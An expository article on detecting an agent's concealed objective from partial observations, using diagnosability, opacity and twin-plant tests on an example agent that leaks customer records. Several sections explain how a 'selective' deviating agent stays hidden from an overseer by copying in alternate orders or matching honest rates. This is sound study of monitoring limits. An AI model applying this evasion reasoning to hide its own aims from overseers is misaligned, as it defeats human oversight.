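# Formal limits on detecting a concealed agent objective from partial observations

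## The overseer, the agent and the model

A discrete event system is one whose behaviour is a sequence of separate events, such as a valve opening, a message arriving or a clerk closing a file. The theory of these systems is a branch of control engineering, and much of it concerns what an outsider can infer about a system when some of its events are hidden. In one such problem, an overseer has given an agent (a person, a machine or a program) an objective and has to infer whether the agent serves that objective or a different one. The overseer knows every way the agent could behave in either case, but sees only some of what it does.

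Detection is difficult because honest and dishonest behaviour overlap. An employee who sells customer records opens, reads and closes the same files as an honest colleague, and may differ only in an action that honest work sometimes requires too. Whether an overseer can tell the two apart depends on which actions the sensors register, the order of the actions, and how far the dishonest employee can hold back. These questions have exact answers in the theory. Some systems are called diagnosable, others are called opaque, and many are neither. In a diagnosable system, the overseer becomes certain of every deviation within a fixed number of further events. In an opaque system, every deviating run looks the same to the overseer as some run without deviation.

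### An agent that handles orders

An example agent opens an order (event a), reads the customer's record (b), sometimes copies the record to a destination outside the firm (c), and closes the order (d). Copying is part of the job, since a courier or a bank may need the record, but an agent that keeps to its job never copies in two consecutive orders. A fifth event, the deviation event h, occurs when the agent begins to serve a concealed objective, in this case getting records out of the firm, and no sensor registers it.

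| Stage | Steps |
|---|---|
| An order without a copy | N0 –a→ N1 –b→ N2 –d→ N0 |
| An order with a copy | N0 –a→ N1 –b→ N2 –c→ N3 –d→ N4 |
| The order after a copy | N4 –a→ N5 –b→ N6 –d→ N0 |
| The deviation | N0 –h→ D0 |
| An order after the deviation | D0 –a→ D1 –b→ D2 –c→ D3 –d→ D0 |
| Extra step, selective agent only | D2 –d→ D0 |

The agent has two versions. The always-copying agent copies a record in every order after h. The selective agent has one more step, from D2 directly to D0, so it may or may not copy a record in each order after h. In both versions, the agent can deviate only in state N0, between two orders, and the deviation is permanent because no event leads from the D states back to the N states.

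### Events, automata and languages

The table describes an automaton, a model with finitely many states in which events move the system from one state to another. The modeller chooses what counts as one event, so opening an order can be a single event even if it takes the agent forty keystrokes. Yin (2026), in *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*, writes such a model as G = (X, Σ, δ, X₀), where X is the set of states, Σ the set of events, δ the rule that gives the possible next states for each state and event, and X₀ the set of starting states. The order-handling agent has eleven states, five events and a single starting state, N0.

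A run is a finite sequence of events that the automaton can produce from a starting state, and the language L(G) is the set of all runs. The sequence abdabcd, which has one order without a copy followed by one with a copy, belongs to L(G). The sequence abcdabcd does not, because it has two consecutive orders with copies and no deviation before them. The sequence habcdabcd does belong, because the deviation h comes first. The model represents the concealed objective only as this difference between what can follow h and what can happen without it. If an agent's private aim never altered its sequence of actions, the same steps would be possible after h as without it, and no amount of observation could reveal the aim.

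### What the overseer sees

The overseer sees only some of the events and none of the states, which the modeller uses to keep track of the system. The projection, written P, erases the events the overseer cannot see and leaves the rest in order. *On Algorithms verifying Initial-and-Final-State Opacity* (Masopust and Osička, 2024) defines P one event at a time. An observable event projects to itself, and an unobservable event projects to the empty sequence ε. The projection of a run is the projections of its events, joined in order.

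Suppose the firm keeps a log of outside transfers and a log of closed orders, so that the overseer sees c and d. Then P(abdabcd) = dcd. An overseer who sees a and d instead gets adad from both this run and abcdabd, because no sensor records the copying, c. That overseer cannot distinguish two runs with the same projection. No choice of sensors for a, b, c and d can distinguish abcd from habcd, since the two runs differ only in h.

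The overseer draws a conclusion by working backwards from an observation α to the runs that could have produced it. Yin writes this set as P⁻¹(α) ∩ L(G), the sequences of events that project to α and that the automaton can produce. When the overseer sees c and d, and the agent may have turned into one that always copies, the set develops as follows.

| Seen so far | Consistent runs without h | Consistent runs with h |
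|---|---|---|
| nothing | ε, a, ab | h, ha, hab |
| c | abc | habc |
| cd | abcd, abcda, abcdab | habcd, habcda, habcdab |
| cdc | none | habcdabc |

When the second c arrives with only one closed order in between, a single run remains, and it contains h, so the overseer now knows that the agent has deviated. This follows the definition in *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on monitoring under partial information, in which an observer knows a statement when it is true in every run compatible with the observations so far. In the first three rows, runs with and without h remain, so the overseer does not know whether the agent has deviated. The selective agent yields the same table, because its extra step adds no run to any of the four rows, but it can avoid ever producing the observation in the last row.

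Erasing an event from the record hides more than showing it as a blank. In Bollig's main setting, every step of the system gives the observer at least a blank, so the observer can count steps. In one example, a system normally shows the signal p at every step but shows a blank when an error occurs, which lets the observer infer the error. If the blank were erased, the record would be an unbroken row of p's, exactly as in a faultless run. Similarly, an overseer of the order-handling agent who saw only c and d but could count hidden steps would normally find two blanks before the first visible event, for a and b, and three if the agent had deviated at the outset. The projection that erases h therefore assumes that the change of objective takes no time that the overseer could notice.

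### A fault during the run or a secret at the start

The event h comes from fault diagnosis, where engineers model a breakdown as an unobservable event. Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1996), in *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models*, work through a small heating and ventilation system with a valve, a pump and a controller. They model each component, including its failures, as a separate automaton, then combine the automata so that an event shared by two components happens in both at once. The only instruments are a pressure sensor on the pump and a flow sensor at the valve. When the pump is running, they register both pressure and flow if the valve is open, but only pressure if it is stuck shut. When the pump is off, they register neither, so a valve that sticks while the pump is off gives no sign until the pump starts. Like the sticking of the valve, the deviation event leaves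 no trace itself, and the overseer can infer it only from its effect on later events.

An agent may also have had its concealed objective from the start. In that case the modeller drops h and gives the automaton two possible starting states, N0 and D0, of which D0 is secret. The overseer then has to determine which state the run started in. Bryans, Koutny and Ryan (2005), in *Modelling Opacity Using Petri Nets*, draw a matching distinction between secrets present when a system starts, such as cryptographic keys, and secrets that enter while it runs. For automata, *Speed Me up if You Can* (2023) uses two disjoint sets of starting states, one secret and one not.

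The choice between the two models affects what an overseer can conclude. For example, an overseer might see d, c, d, c from the always-copying agent. If the model includes h, exactly one run fits, abdhabcdabc, which is an honest order, the deviation, then two orders with copies. If the model instead has two starting states and no h, no run fits, because an agent that started in D0 would have copied in its first order, and one that started in N0 would not have copied in two consecutive orders. An overseer who assumed that the objective was fixed from the start therefore has no explanation for the observations. This is evidence against the model, but it doesn't support a conclusion about the agent.

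The models also differ on whether the overseer can clear an agent. If the objective is fixed at the start and the only alternative to honesty is always copying, a single closed order without a copy proves that the agent will always be honest. With h in the model, the overseer can never be certain that the agent is still honest, even with sensors on all four of the other events. An honest run that ends in N0 looks the same as that run with h added at the end. An honest run that ends in any other state looks the same as a run in which h occurred at the agent's last visit to N0. For example, abcdab looks the same as habcdab. The same holds for the selective agent.

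A model with h also covers the early deviator, since h can be the first event of the run. Conversely, a modeller can record in every state where the run began, and Yin notes that this turns a question about the starting state into one about the current state. The same methods of analysis therefore work for both questions. The right model depends on the agent and cannot be determined by mathematics alone.

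### Where the two theories come from

Fault diagnosis for discrete event systems began in American industry in the early 1990s. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) is a participants' account. Feng Lin spent the summer of 1992 at Ford, where engineers wanted cars to diagnose their own faults on the road, for example in the exhaust gas recirculation system. In the academic year 1992–93, Kasim Sinnamohideen of Johnson Controls spent a sabbatical at the University of Michigan with a similar problem in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, where faulty parts are hard to reach. Both companies had few sensors. Sinnamohideen held that for abrupt faults, such as a valve that sticks or a pump that fails, a coarse model with discrete transitions was better than detailed differential equations. The Michigan group published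 its definition of diagnosability in 1995, with the doctoral student Meera Sampath as first author. That definition marked faults by events, whereas Lin's 1994 framework had marked them by sets of states, so researchers could use either representation from the start.

Opacity came from computer security about ten years later. Mazaré introduced it in 2004 to analyse cryptographic protocols. It protects only one particular item of information, whereas non-interference, an older approach to secrecy, requires that no information at all pass from the secret part of a system to the public part. Bryans and colleagues point out that non-interference fits a secret ballot badly, because an observer may learn that a certain person voted but must not learn how. They formulated opacity for Petri nets, a kind of model in which tokens move between places, and *Opacity generalised to transition systems*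 (Bryans, Koutny and colleagues, 2008) extended it and linked it to anonymity.

Control engineers took up the idea soon afterwards. According to Lafortune and colleagues, the version for automata with secret states grew out of a two-week visit Hadjicostis made to the INRIA research institute in Rennes in 2006. Hervé Marchand's group at the same institute came to opacity through other work, applying fault diagnosis techniques to detect intruders in a system. That was probably the closest this early research came to the overseer's problem, because it used methods designed for faults such as broken valves to detect deliberate misconduct.

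### What the interpretation assumes

Reading "fault" or "secret" as "concealed objective" is an interpretation that the founders of neither theory had in mind, though it has some precedent. In *Secure Your Intention*, Yang and Yin (2020) treat a system's intention to do something later as the secret, and ask whether an outsider can become sure of it too early. Their secret act is still in the future, whereas the agent here already pursues its concealed objective. In *Existential Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems with State Observations* (2026), the secret is which agent carried out a critical piece of behaviour. The modeller chooses what counts as the secret, and the mathematics is the same whatever the choice. But the interpretation relies on several assumptions, some of which are harder to justify for an agent with objectives than for a valve.

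The strongest assumption is that the overseer has a correct, finite model of the agent, including its behaviour under the concealed objective. Bryans and colleagues likewise assume that the adversary knows the full construction of the system, and they compare this to Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. This is a worst case for someone protecting a secret, so it is prudent to assume it. The overseer is in the adversary's position, so for the overseer the same assumption is a best case. If the model were wrong and honest agents sometimes copied in two consecutive orders, an overseer who observed cdc could convict an innocent agent. Work in the neighbouring field of goal recognition, which involves inferring an agent's goal from its movements, relies on a comparable assumption. *WoRD* (2026), a method for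 tracking an agent on its way to an unknown destination, assumes that the candidate destinations are finite in number and known to the observer.

The overseer is also passive. It watches without intervening, like the intruder in most of the opacity literature that Yin surveys. *WoRD* also assumes that the agent acts as it would if nobody were watching. The theory of discrete event systems does not need this assumption, because a language contains every run the agent might choose, including those it would choose to escape notice. The model therefore already includes an agent that plans around the overseer, as long as that agent keeps to the listed steps. The selective agent can be such a planner. The model does not cover an agent that tampers with the sensors, because the projection would no longer describe what the overseer sees.

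The overseer is also assumed to have perfect memory. Bollig compares runs by the whole sequence of observations up to the present, and shows that such an observer never loses knowledge once gained. In the order-handling example, an overseer who remembers cdc has proof of deviation, but one who remembers only the latest visible event, c, does not, because any honest agent sometimes produces c.

Finally, the standard is certainty. The overseer cannot conclude that the agent has deviated if even one honest run fits the observations, however improbable that run is. Lafortune and colleagues accordingly describe opacity as "plausible deniability". If the model is right, the standard protects honest agents from suspicion based on weak evidence. Its results also do not depend on any estimate of how often agents deviate. But it excludes evidence that most overseers would want to use. If honest agents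 copy a record once in a hundred orders, and this one has copied a record in every second order for a year, the overseer still cannot conclude that it has deviated.

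## Stating what counts as detection

An overseer who defines detection as certainty must also decide how soon certainty must come and which deviations must lead to it. These choices can change whether a concealed objective counts as detectable, even when the agent and sensors stay the same.

### Detection by a deadline

The 1995 definition of diagnosability by Sampath and colleagues sets one deadline for the whole system. Lafortune and colleagues restate it for a single fault. With h as that fault, a language L is diagnosable under the projection P if

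(∃n) (∀s containing h) (∀t ∈ L/s) [ |t| ≥ n ⇒ every ω in P⁻¹[P(st)] ∩ L contains h ].

Here L/s is the set of possible continuations of the run s, and |t| is the number of events in t. The definition requires a number n such that, n events after any deviation, every run that fits the observations contains h. Because n is fixed before the deviation and continuation are chosen, the same n must work for all of them, including those an agent might choose because they look innocent.

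The original definition also sorts faults into types, each with its own n, and requires the overseer to identify the type. If an agent might start selling records or sabotaging orders, the model would need two deviation events. An overseer who knew that one of them had occurred but not which would not meet the requirement.

The definition usually comes with two assumptions: some further event is always possible, and the system cannot run forever through unobservable events alone. Without these assumptions, an agent could deviate and then never do anything the overseer could see. Hu, Miao and colleagues (2025) adopt both in *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems*.

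Suppose the agent always copies and the overseer sees c and d. Six events after h, the run habcdab looks the same to the overseer as the honest run abcdab. The seventh event is a second copy, which completes the incriminating observation cdc. The smallest deadline that works is therefore n = 7, and by then two records have left the firm. The overseer would do equally well seeing a or b instead of d, since any of the three shows where one order ends and the next begins.

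Bollig compares requiring detection by a deadline with requiring only eventual detection. The two requirements are equivalent in a finite automaton where every infinite run counts as possible, because eventual detection there implies detection within a fixed number of steps. They differ only when the model has an extra rule that excludes some infinite runs. In Bollig's example, the system must show a telltale signal at some point after an error, but may delay it for any finite time.

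A deadline for detecting deviation also lets the overseer confirm, after a delay, that an agent was honest. For an observer who can count steps, Bollig proves that a system is diagnosable within D steps exactly when the observer of any faultless run knows that it was faultless up to D steps earlier. Similarly, in the order-handling example, when an order closes without a copy, the overseer knows that the always-copying agent was still honest then. An honest agent closes at least every second order without a copy, so the latest proof of its honesty is never more than six events old, though the overseer cannot rule out that the agent has deviated since.

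The 1995 paper sets a weaker requirement for faults that may lie dormant. The modeller assigns each fault a set of observable events, called indicators, and requires detection only in runs where an indicator follows the fault. The deadline for detection then starts at the indicator. For the valve that sticks while the pump is off, the pump starting would be a suitable indicator.

Suppose the order-handling agent could avoid copying indefinitely after h but, once it had copied one record, had to copy one in every later order. It would not be diagnosable, because it might never copy. It would meet the weaker requirement with c as the indicator and n = 4, because the four events after the first c are d, a, b and a second c. The selective agent fails even the weaker requirement, because it can copy one record and then never copy again.

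### Secrets in the past and the present

Definitions of opacity specify what the overseer must never learn. *Comparing the Notions of Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems* (Balun and Masopust, 2021) sets out the main forms, which differ in which moment the secret is about.

| Form of opacity | What the overseer can never know for certain | Question about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial-state | that the system started in a secret state | Did it have the concealed objective from the start? |
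| Current-state | that the system is in a secret state now | Is it serving that objective at this moment? |
| K-step | that the system was in a secret state at a given moment within the last K observations | Was it serving that objective when it handled a recent order? |
| Infinite-step | the same, for any earlier moment | Was it serving that objective when it handled a given order, however long ago? |

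The forms of opacity that cover past states are stricter, because later events can reveal an earlier state. Suppose no sensor records copying, but the destination sometimes returns a receipt that the firm logs after the order has closed. Let the secret state be the one in which a copy is in transit. The overseer cannot tell when the system is in this state. By the time the receipt arrives, the system has left the secret state, but the overseer learns that it was there one observation earlier. Such a system has current-state opacity but not 1-step opacity.

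A system is K-step opaque if, for every run st that is in a secret state after s and has at most K observable events in t, there is another run s't' with P(s') = P(s) and P(t') = P(t) that is in a non-secret state after s'. With K = 0, this is current-state opacity. Balun and Masopust cite a result that an automaton with n states is infinite-step opaque exactly when it is (2ⁿ − 2)-step opaque. The order-handling agent has eleven states, so if looking back up to 2,046 observations never reveals that it was in a secret state, looking back further never will either.

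Current-state, K-step and infinite-step opacity coincide when a deviation is permanent. If the overseer's observations are consistent with a run in which the agent is still honest, the agent was also honest at every earlier moment of that run. The three notions can differ when an agent serves a concealed objective for a while and then returns to its job.

Duan, Hadjicostis and Li (2022), in *Event Concealment and Concealability Enforcement in Discrete Event Systems Under Partial Observation*, define the property directly for events. A secret event is concealable if every run that contains it looks the same as some run that does not. They also show how to turn this into current-state opacity by adding a second copy of every state. The system moves into the copies when the secret event occurs and stays there. In the order-handling model, the D states already serve as these copies, so concealability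 of h and current-state opacity of the D states are the same property.

Opacity prevents an observer from ever being certain that the secret event occurred, but as Bollig points out, the observer may sometimes know that it did not. Suppose an agent either is honest from the start or has a concealed objective that it pursues by memorising records and never copying them. If the overseer sees the agent copy a record, the agent must be honest. As long as the overseer sees no copying, it remains uncertain, because an honest agent may also never copy records.

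### Warning before the act

An overseer may want to know about a deviation before it happens. Genc and Lafortune (2009) studied this problem in *Predictability of event occurrences in partially-observed discrete-event systems*, and Hu and colleagues give a current definition. A system is prognosable if every run that ends in the fault has an earlier point at which a warning would be justified. A warning is justified when every run that has the same observations and is faultless so far is certain to reach the fault within some number of further events. A stricter version requires the warning to come k observations ahead.

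*On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates the two guarantees in such a warning system. There are no missed alarms if the overseer can predict every fault K steps ahead, and no false alarms if a fault always follows within M steps of an alarm. The corresponding secrecy property, pre-opacity, requires that an outsider can never predict a visit to a secret state too far in advance.

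The deviation event h is unpredictable in both versions of the example. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) uses the term boundary state for a normal state from which a fault may come next, and here that state is N0. An agent in N0 may deviate, but it may also process orders honestly forever. Hu and colleagues prove that prediction fails whenever a normal run with the same observations can continue forever without a fault. Better sensors would not help, because at N0 no deviation has happened yet. The same holds for any agent that is always free not to deviate.

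Predicting the harm is more promising than predicting the change of objective. In *Predictability of Sequence Patterns in Discrete Event Systems*, Jéron, Marchand and colleagues study warnings that come before a system completes a whole pattern of events. If the pattern is a deviation followed by three copies, the overseer of the always-copying agent can warn four events ahead, because the second copy proves the deviation at the seventh event after h and the third copy inevitably follows at the eleventh. If two copies are enough to cause the harm, no reliable warning is possible, because an honest agent could have produced everything the overseer saw before the second copy. The overseer can never give a reliable warning about the selective agent, because that agent can always stop copying.

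### Always, sometimes or never

Diagnosability and opacity are opposing properties, but a system can lack both. Duan and colleagues prove that a system with a concealable event is not diagnosable for that event, and stress that the converse is false. An event is not concealable if even one run reveals it, whereas diagnosability requires every sufficiently long deviating run to be revealing.

To express the division in terms of sets of observations, let L_N be the set of runs without h, L_D the set of runs with h, and L_D(n) the set of runs in which at least n events follow h.

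- The deviation never shows if P(L_D) ⊆ P(L_N).
- It always shows if P(L_D(n)) ∩ P(L_N) = ∅ for some n.
- It sometimes shows in every other case.

*Opacity Of Discrete Event Systems* (Ben Kalefa, 2013) uses a similar scheme from Feng Lin. One language is strongly opaque with respect to another if its projection lies inside the other's, weakly opaque if the projections overlap, and not opaque if they are disjoint. To apply the scheme to diagnosis, the overseer has to allow for a delay, because nothing visible has changed at the instant of the deviation. According to *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010), a system is not diagnosable exactly when, for every delay, some run that has been faulty for at least that long looks the same as some faultless run.

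*Manifestability Verification of Discrete Event Systems* (Ye, Dague and He, 2019) calls a fault manifestable if at least one faulty run looks different from every normal run. This property separates faults that can sometimes be detected from those that never can. Manifestability, not diagnosability, is therefore the exact opposite of concealability. The paper's procedure classifies a system as diagnosable, manifestable but not diagnosable, or neither.

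| Agent | Events the overseer sees | Does the deviation show? |
|---|---|---|
| Always-copying | c and at least one of a, b and d | Always, by the seventh event after h |
| Always-copying | any events except c | Never |
| Selective | c and at least one of a, b and d | Sometimes: if it copies in two consecutive orders |
| Selective | any events except c | Never |
| Either | c only | Never |

If the overseer cannot see c, every order looks like an order without a copy, and an honest agent may process any number of those. If the overseer sees only c, the log shows only the number of copies, and an honest agent can reach any number by processing enough orders, so no count rules out an honest agent. This case also violates the usual assumption about unobservable events, because an agent that never copies could work forever without appearing in the log.

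Suppose the overseer of the selective agent sees a, b, c and d, which is everything except h. If the agent copies in two consecutive orders, the second copy reveals it. But if it copies in every other order, its run is habcdabdabcdabd... Without the h, this is an honest run, however long it continues. The agent could also stop copying altogether and look like an honest agent whose orders never need a copy.

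Conditions within the middle category also differ. Ye and colleagues mention a stronger form of manifestability, in which every occurrence of the fault can show in at least one of its possible futures. *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* (2017) describes A-diagnosability, which comes from the study of random systems and requires every faulty run to have, at every point, a continuation that reveals the fault. The selective agent meets both conditions because it can always go on to copy in two consecutive orders. An agent that could stop after a few thefts and behave honestly from then on would meet only the first. Its deviation could have shown when it occurred, but if the agent stopped without being detected, no later observation would reveal it.

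### Same behaviour, different objectives

No sensor on behaviour can distinguish objectives that produce the same behaviour, just as none can distinguish abcd from habcd. To separate such objectives, the overseer would need other evidence, such as a record of the agent's reasoning, or would have to put the agent in a situation where the objectives call for different actions.

This limit applies in full only when the agent sends the same records to the same places as an honest agent might, but for a different reason. A gap in the sensors is easily mistaken for it. In the example, c stands for any copy to an outside destination. If the selective agent sends its copies to a rival firm and an honest agent would send them to a courier, their behaviour differs, but the log of transfers is too coarse to show it. If the log recorded destinations, the modeller could split c into two events, and one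 copy to the rival might be proof enough.

The limit also restricts the agent. With c and another event visible, the selective agent can stay undetected only by copying in at most every other order, which an honest agent could also do. To stay hidden, it must therefore give up half of what it could otherwise take, even if the overseer never identifies it. If the firm could reorganise its work so that honest agents never needed to copy in more than one order out of ten, and changed the model to match, an undetected agent would have to keep to that limit too.

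How reassuring the bound is depends on the harm a single copy can do, because it limits the number of copies but not the harm each one does. Fifty records in a rival's hands are worse than fifty with a courier. The bound also doesn't apply to an agent that no longer cares about staying hidden. That agent can keep to the honest pattern for years and then copy in every order until somebody stops it. The firm would detect it at the second copy in a row, which is early if the firm loses one record at a time but too late if losing one record is enough to ruin it.

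Ye and colleagues borrowed the word "manifestability" from a philosopher who held that two systems that differ mentally must differ physically in at least some circumstances. The selective agent satisfies that thesis, since no honest agent could produce some of its possible runs. But an agent that chooses its own actions can avoid those runs, and an overseer who only watches cannot force it into them.

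### Matching the requirement to the harm

Ye and colleagues recommend diagnosability for faults that may have dramatic consequences unless someone detects them with certainty and takes corrective action. For faults that only degrade a system until its next maintenance, they consider manifestability enough, and it needs fewer sensors. Their argument assumes that every behaviour in the model has a probability above zero, so a manifestable fault will be observed after enough runs. That assumption is reasonable for a worn pump but much less so for an agent with a reason to hide, because the selective agent can give the revealing behaviour a probability of exactly zero. Against such an agent, manifestability gives the overseer only a chance of detection.

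Diagnosability suits harm that builds up gradually, because the overseer can work out how much would be lost before the detection deadline. For the always-copying agent, a deadline of seven events means two copied records, and the firm can decide whether that loss is acceptable. If an act would be disastrous the first time, the overseer needs to predict it or, where prediction is impossible, prevent it without relying on detection. The indicator-based requirement suits a concealed objective that does no harm until a visible event activates it, but it is a poor fit if the agent can do damage without triggering any indicator.

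The questions about the past become important after detection, when the firm has to decide which earlier work to recheck. With the always-copying agent, the firm knows where to start, because the deviation must have come just before the first of the two consecutive copies. But suppose the selective agent copies in its first, third and fourth orders. The fourth order proves the deviation, but h may have occurred at the start or after the second order. The overseer can be certain that the agent made the last two copies after deviating but will never know whether the first was honest, so a prudent firm would treat every copy the agent ever made as suspect.

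A common objection is that certainty is too strict a standard for detection. Ye and colleagues observe that a diagnosable system often needs so many sensors that it is too expensive to build. The verdicts can also depend on steps that hardly ever occur. Suppose the modeller learns that honest agents copy a record immediately after an order with a copy, perhaps once in a million orders, and adds a step from N6 to N3 on event c. Any number of consecutive copies then becomes possible in an honest run, and the verdict on the always-copying agent changes from "always" to "never", even though that agent's own behaviour after h is the same as before.

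The strictness can also mislead in the other direction. An agent would count as perfectly hidden even if the only innocent explanation for its behavior were a one-in-a-million event, because this form of opacity, as Lafortune and colleagues note, does not measure how opaque a system is. Probabilistic versions of these definitions address this, but they require reliable figures for how often honest and deviating agents take each action.

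Those figures are hardest to obtain for the agents that matter most. A selective agent that knows how often honest colleagues copy can match their rate, so its rate is no evidence against it. The prohibition on consecutive copies is cruder, but it holds regardless of what the agent knows about the overseer's methods. The strict standard is therefore easier to defend than its critics suggest when an accusation has serious consequences, but it is far too demanding as a condition for examining an agent more closely.

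## Testing whether a deviation will show

The definitions of diagnosability and opacity cover every run of a system, and even the order-handling agent has infinitely many runs. A modeller can still test both properties, because the automaton has finitely many states and any long enough run must revisit one. For each test, the modeller builds a finite structure from the model. They search it for a loop in which a deviation stays hidden to test diagnosability, and for an observation that only a deviating agent can produce to test opacity. Both tests require only the model and a list of the sensors, so the modeller can run them before the agent handles its first order.

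### The diagnoser

The original test uses a diagnoser, a state estimator whose states also record whether a deviation may have occurred. In the construction Lafortune and colleagues describe, the modeller combines the system with a small label automaton, which switches from "normal" to "faulty" when the fault occurs and never switches back. Every state of the combined model shows whether the fault has happened. The order-handling model already has this feature, because the agent is in an N state before h and in a D state after it.

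The modeller then replaces single states with sets of states, called estimates. The initial estimate contains every state the system may be in before the overseer has seen anything. For each visible event, the next estimate contains every state the system can reach from the current estimate by that event and any hidden events after it. The modeller continues until no new estimates appear. If the overseer sees c and d, there are only five estimates.

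| Estimate | States | After c | After d |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | N0, N1, N2, D0, D1, D2 | E2 | E1 |
| E2 | N3, D3 | – | E3 |
| E3 | N4, N5, N6, D0, D1, D2 | E4 | E1 |
| E4 | D3 | – | E5 |
| E5 | D0, D1, D2 | E4 | – (always-copying) or E5 (selective) |

E1 has six states because the agent may already have opened an order and read the record, and may have deviated before that. A deviation is possible but unproven in E1, E2 and E3, and certain in E4 and E5.

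Sampath and colleagues use the diagnoser both to test a design in advance and to detect failures while the system runs. In the second use, the overseer looks up the next row of the table after each visible event. Perfect memory is therefore a less demanding assumption than it sounds, at least here, because the overseer only has to remember one of five values instead of the whole history. If the full table is too large to build, the overseer can calculate only the current estimate and update it after each event. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* notes that a single update takes little computation even when the table is exponentially large.

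### Indeterminate cycles

The test can still succeed even if the diagnoser can stay uncertain forever. An honest agent that never copies keeps the overseer in E1 indefinitely, which is harmless. The test fails if a deviating agent can do the same. Sampath's group called the loops that allow this indeterminate cycles. Each is a loop of uncertain estimates that matches two loops in the system itself, one through honest states and one through deviating states, with the same visible events.

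The table has two loops of uncertain estimates. The first goes from E1 back to E1 on d. An honest agent follows it by handling orders without copying, but the always-copying agent cannot, because its only possible event in D2 is c. The second goes from E1 to E2 on c, to E3 on d and back to E1 on another d. An honest agent follows it by copying in every other order. The always-copying agent can follow it as far as E3, but then it has to copy again, which moves the overseer's estimate to E4. Neither loop is indeterminate, so this agent is diagnosable.

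For the selective agent, both loops are indeterminate because the step from D2 to D0 lets it close an order without copying. Yet its table differs from the other agent's in only one entry, in row E5, where the overseer is already certain. The modeller therefore cannot determine the verdict from the estimates alone and must also check which loops exist in the underlying system. Lafortune and colleagues mention an extended diagnoser, credited to Sampath, that avoids this check by also storing the preceding system states.

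A system fails to be diagnosable exactly when it has an indeterminate cycle. The deviating run and the honest run can both repeat such a cycle any number of times, so no deadline n is long enough. For the converse, suppose the system is not diagnosable. Then for every n, some deviating run remains unproven n events after h. The order-handling agent has four deviating states and three uncertain estimates, giving twelve combinations. A run that remains unproven for twelve events after h makes thirteen visits to these combinations, counting the one it starts in, so it must visit one of them twice. The agent can repeat the stretch between those two visits forever while the overseer stays uncertain.

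*Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* turns this argument into a procedure. The modeller runs the system and the estimator side by side and searches for a loop in which the true state is deviating but the estimate still contains an honest state. The selective agent has such a loop at D0 and E1, because a, b and d return the agent to D0 and the overseer to E1.

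### The twin-plant test

The diagnoser tracks every state that fits the observations, but refuting diagnosability requires only two runs that look alike, one with the deviation and one without. *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2001) uses this fact to test diagnosability without building the diagnoser. Yoo and Lafortune independently found the same kind of test at about the same time.

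The modeller runs two copies of the system side by side. Only the left copy may take h, the deviating step. A visible event happens in both copies at once, while a hidden event happens in one copy as the other waits. Every pair of states the copies can reach therefore corresponds to two runs with the same projection. The system fails the test if, after h, some pair can return to itself through a loop in which the left copy moves.

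Applied to the always-copying agent, the test gives different answers for different sensors.

| Events seen | Pairs reached (left copy, right copy) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and d | (N0, N0) –h→ (D0, N0) –a→ (D1, N1) –b→ (D2, N2) –c, left only→ (D3, N2) –d→ (D0, N0) | (D0, N0) returns to itself |
| c and d | (N0, N0) –h→ (D0, N0) –a and b in each copy→ (D2, N2) –c→ (D3, N3) –d→ (D0, N4) –a and b in each copy→ (D2, N6) | The copies can go no further |

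With a, b and d visible, the left copy sends out a record in every order and the right copy never does, but the overseer sees abdabd… from both, so the deviation can stay hidden forever. With c and d visible, the two copies get stuck at (D2, N6). The left copy's only next event is copying a record, and the right copy's is closing the order. The overseer sees both events, so neither copy can move unless the other makes the same move. Every route leads to this pair, so there is no loop and the agent is diagnosable.

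If the model includes several types of deviation, such as selling records and sabotaging orders, the modeller runs the test once for each type. In the test for selling, a run that contains only sabotage counts as innocent, because the overseer must be able to tell selling from sabotage.

### Reading the worst delay off the pairs

When a system passes, the modeller can use the same pairs to find the longest possible detection delay. They count every event of the left copy after h, whether or not the overseer sees it, but not events that happen only in the right copy. There are no loops, so there is a longest path, which for the always-copying agent with c and d visible is a, b, c, d, a, b. A deviating run can therefore still look like an honest run to the overseer after six events, but not after seven, so the worst delay is seven events.

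*A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* describes a variant for an overseer who has already chosen a deadline. The left copy carries a counter that starts at zero when the fault occurs and rises by one with each later event. The deadline fails if the counter can reach it while the right copy still produces the same observations as the left. In the example, the counter can reach six but not seven.

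A modeller without a set deadline can use the same variant, because the number of pairs limits the delay. The order-handling agent has four deviating and seven honest states, which makes 28 pairs after h. A path without loops visits each pair at most once, so it has at most 27 steps. If a choice of sensors makes this agent diagnosable, the delay is therefore at most 28 events. The modeller can test a deadline of 28 and, if it holds, use binary search to find the smallest deadline that works.

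The pairs also show where better sensors would not help. Even with a, b, c and d all visible, the copies move in step through the two orders and again get stuck at (D2, N6), so the delay is still seven. The evidence is the second copy, which comes no sooner when the agent is seen opening and reading orders.

The deadline is measured in system events and doesn't include the time it takes the overseer to learn of them. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (2026) extends the definition to signals that arrive after an unknown delay, where the overseer must still distinguish faulty from healthy runs. Faster transmission never makes this harder. If the firm received its transfer log once a week, the seventh event would still be enough in principle to tell whether the agent had deviated, but the agent might have copied many more records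 before anyone read the log.

### Testing for opacity

To refute diagnosability, it is enough to show that a deviating run and an honest run exist that look alike for as long as one likes. Refuting opacity takes more than two runs, because a single honest run with the same observations keeps a deviating run secret. The modeller has to show that a deviating run exists such that *all* runs that look like it deviate too. Zhao, Yin and Li (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, express both properties in HyperLTL, a logic with quantifiers over runs, so that a single program can check either. They rank the properties by difficulty using the number of switches between "some run" and "all runs".

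The estimator already collects all the runs that fit an observation, so to test for opacity the modeller just builds the reachable estimates and looks for one that contains only deviating states. When c and d are visible, the selective agent has two such estimates, E4 and E5, so its deviation is not opaque. The shortest path to E4 produces the observation cdc, which reveals the deviation.

If the overseer sees a, b and d but not c, the selective agent has six reachable estimates:

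- {N0, D0}
- {N1, D1}
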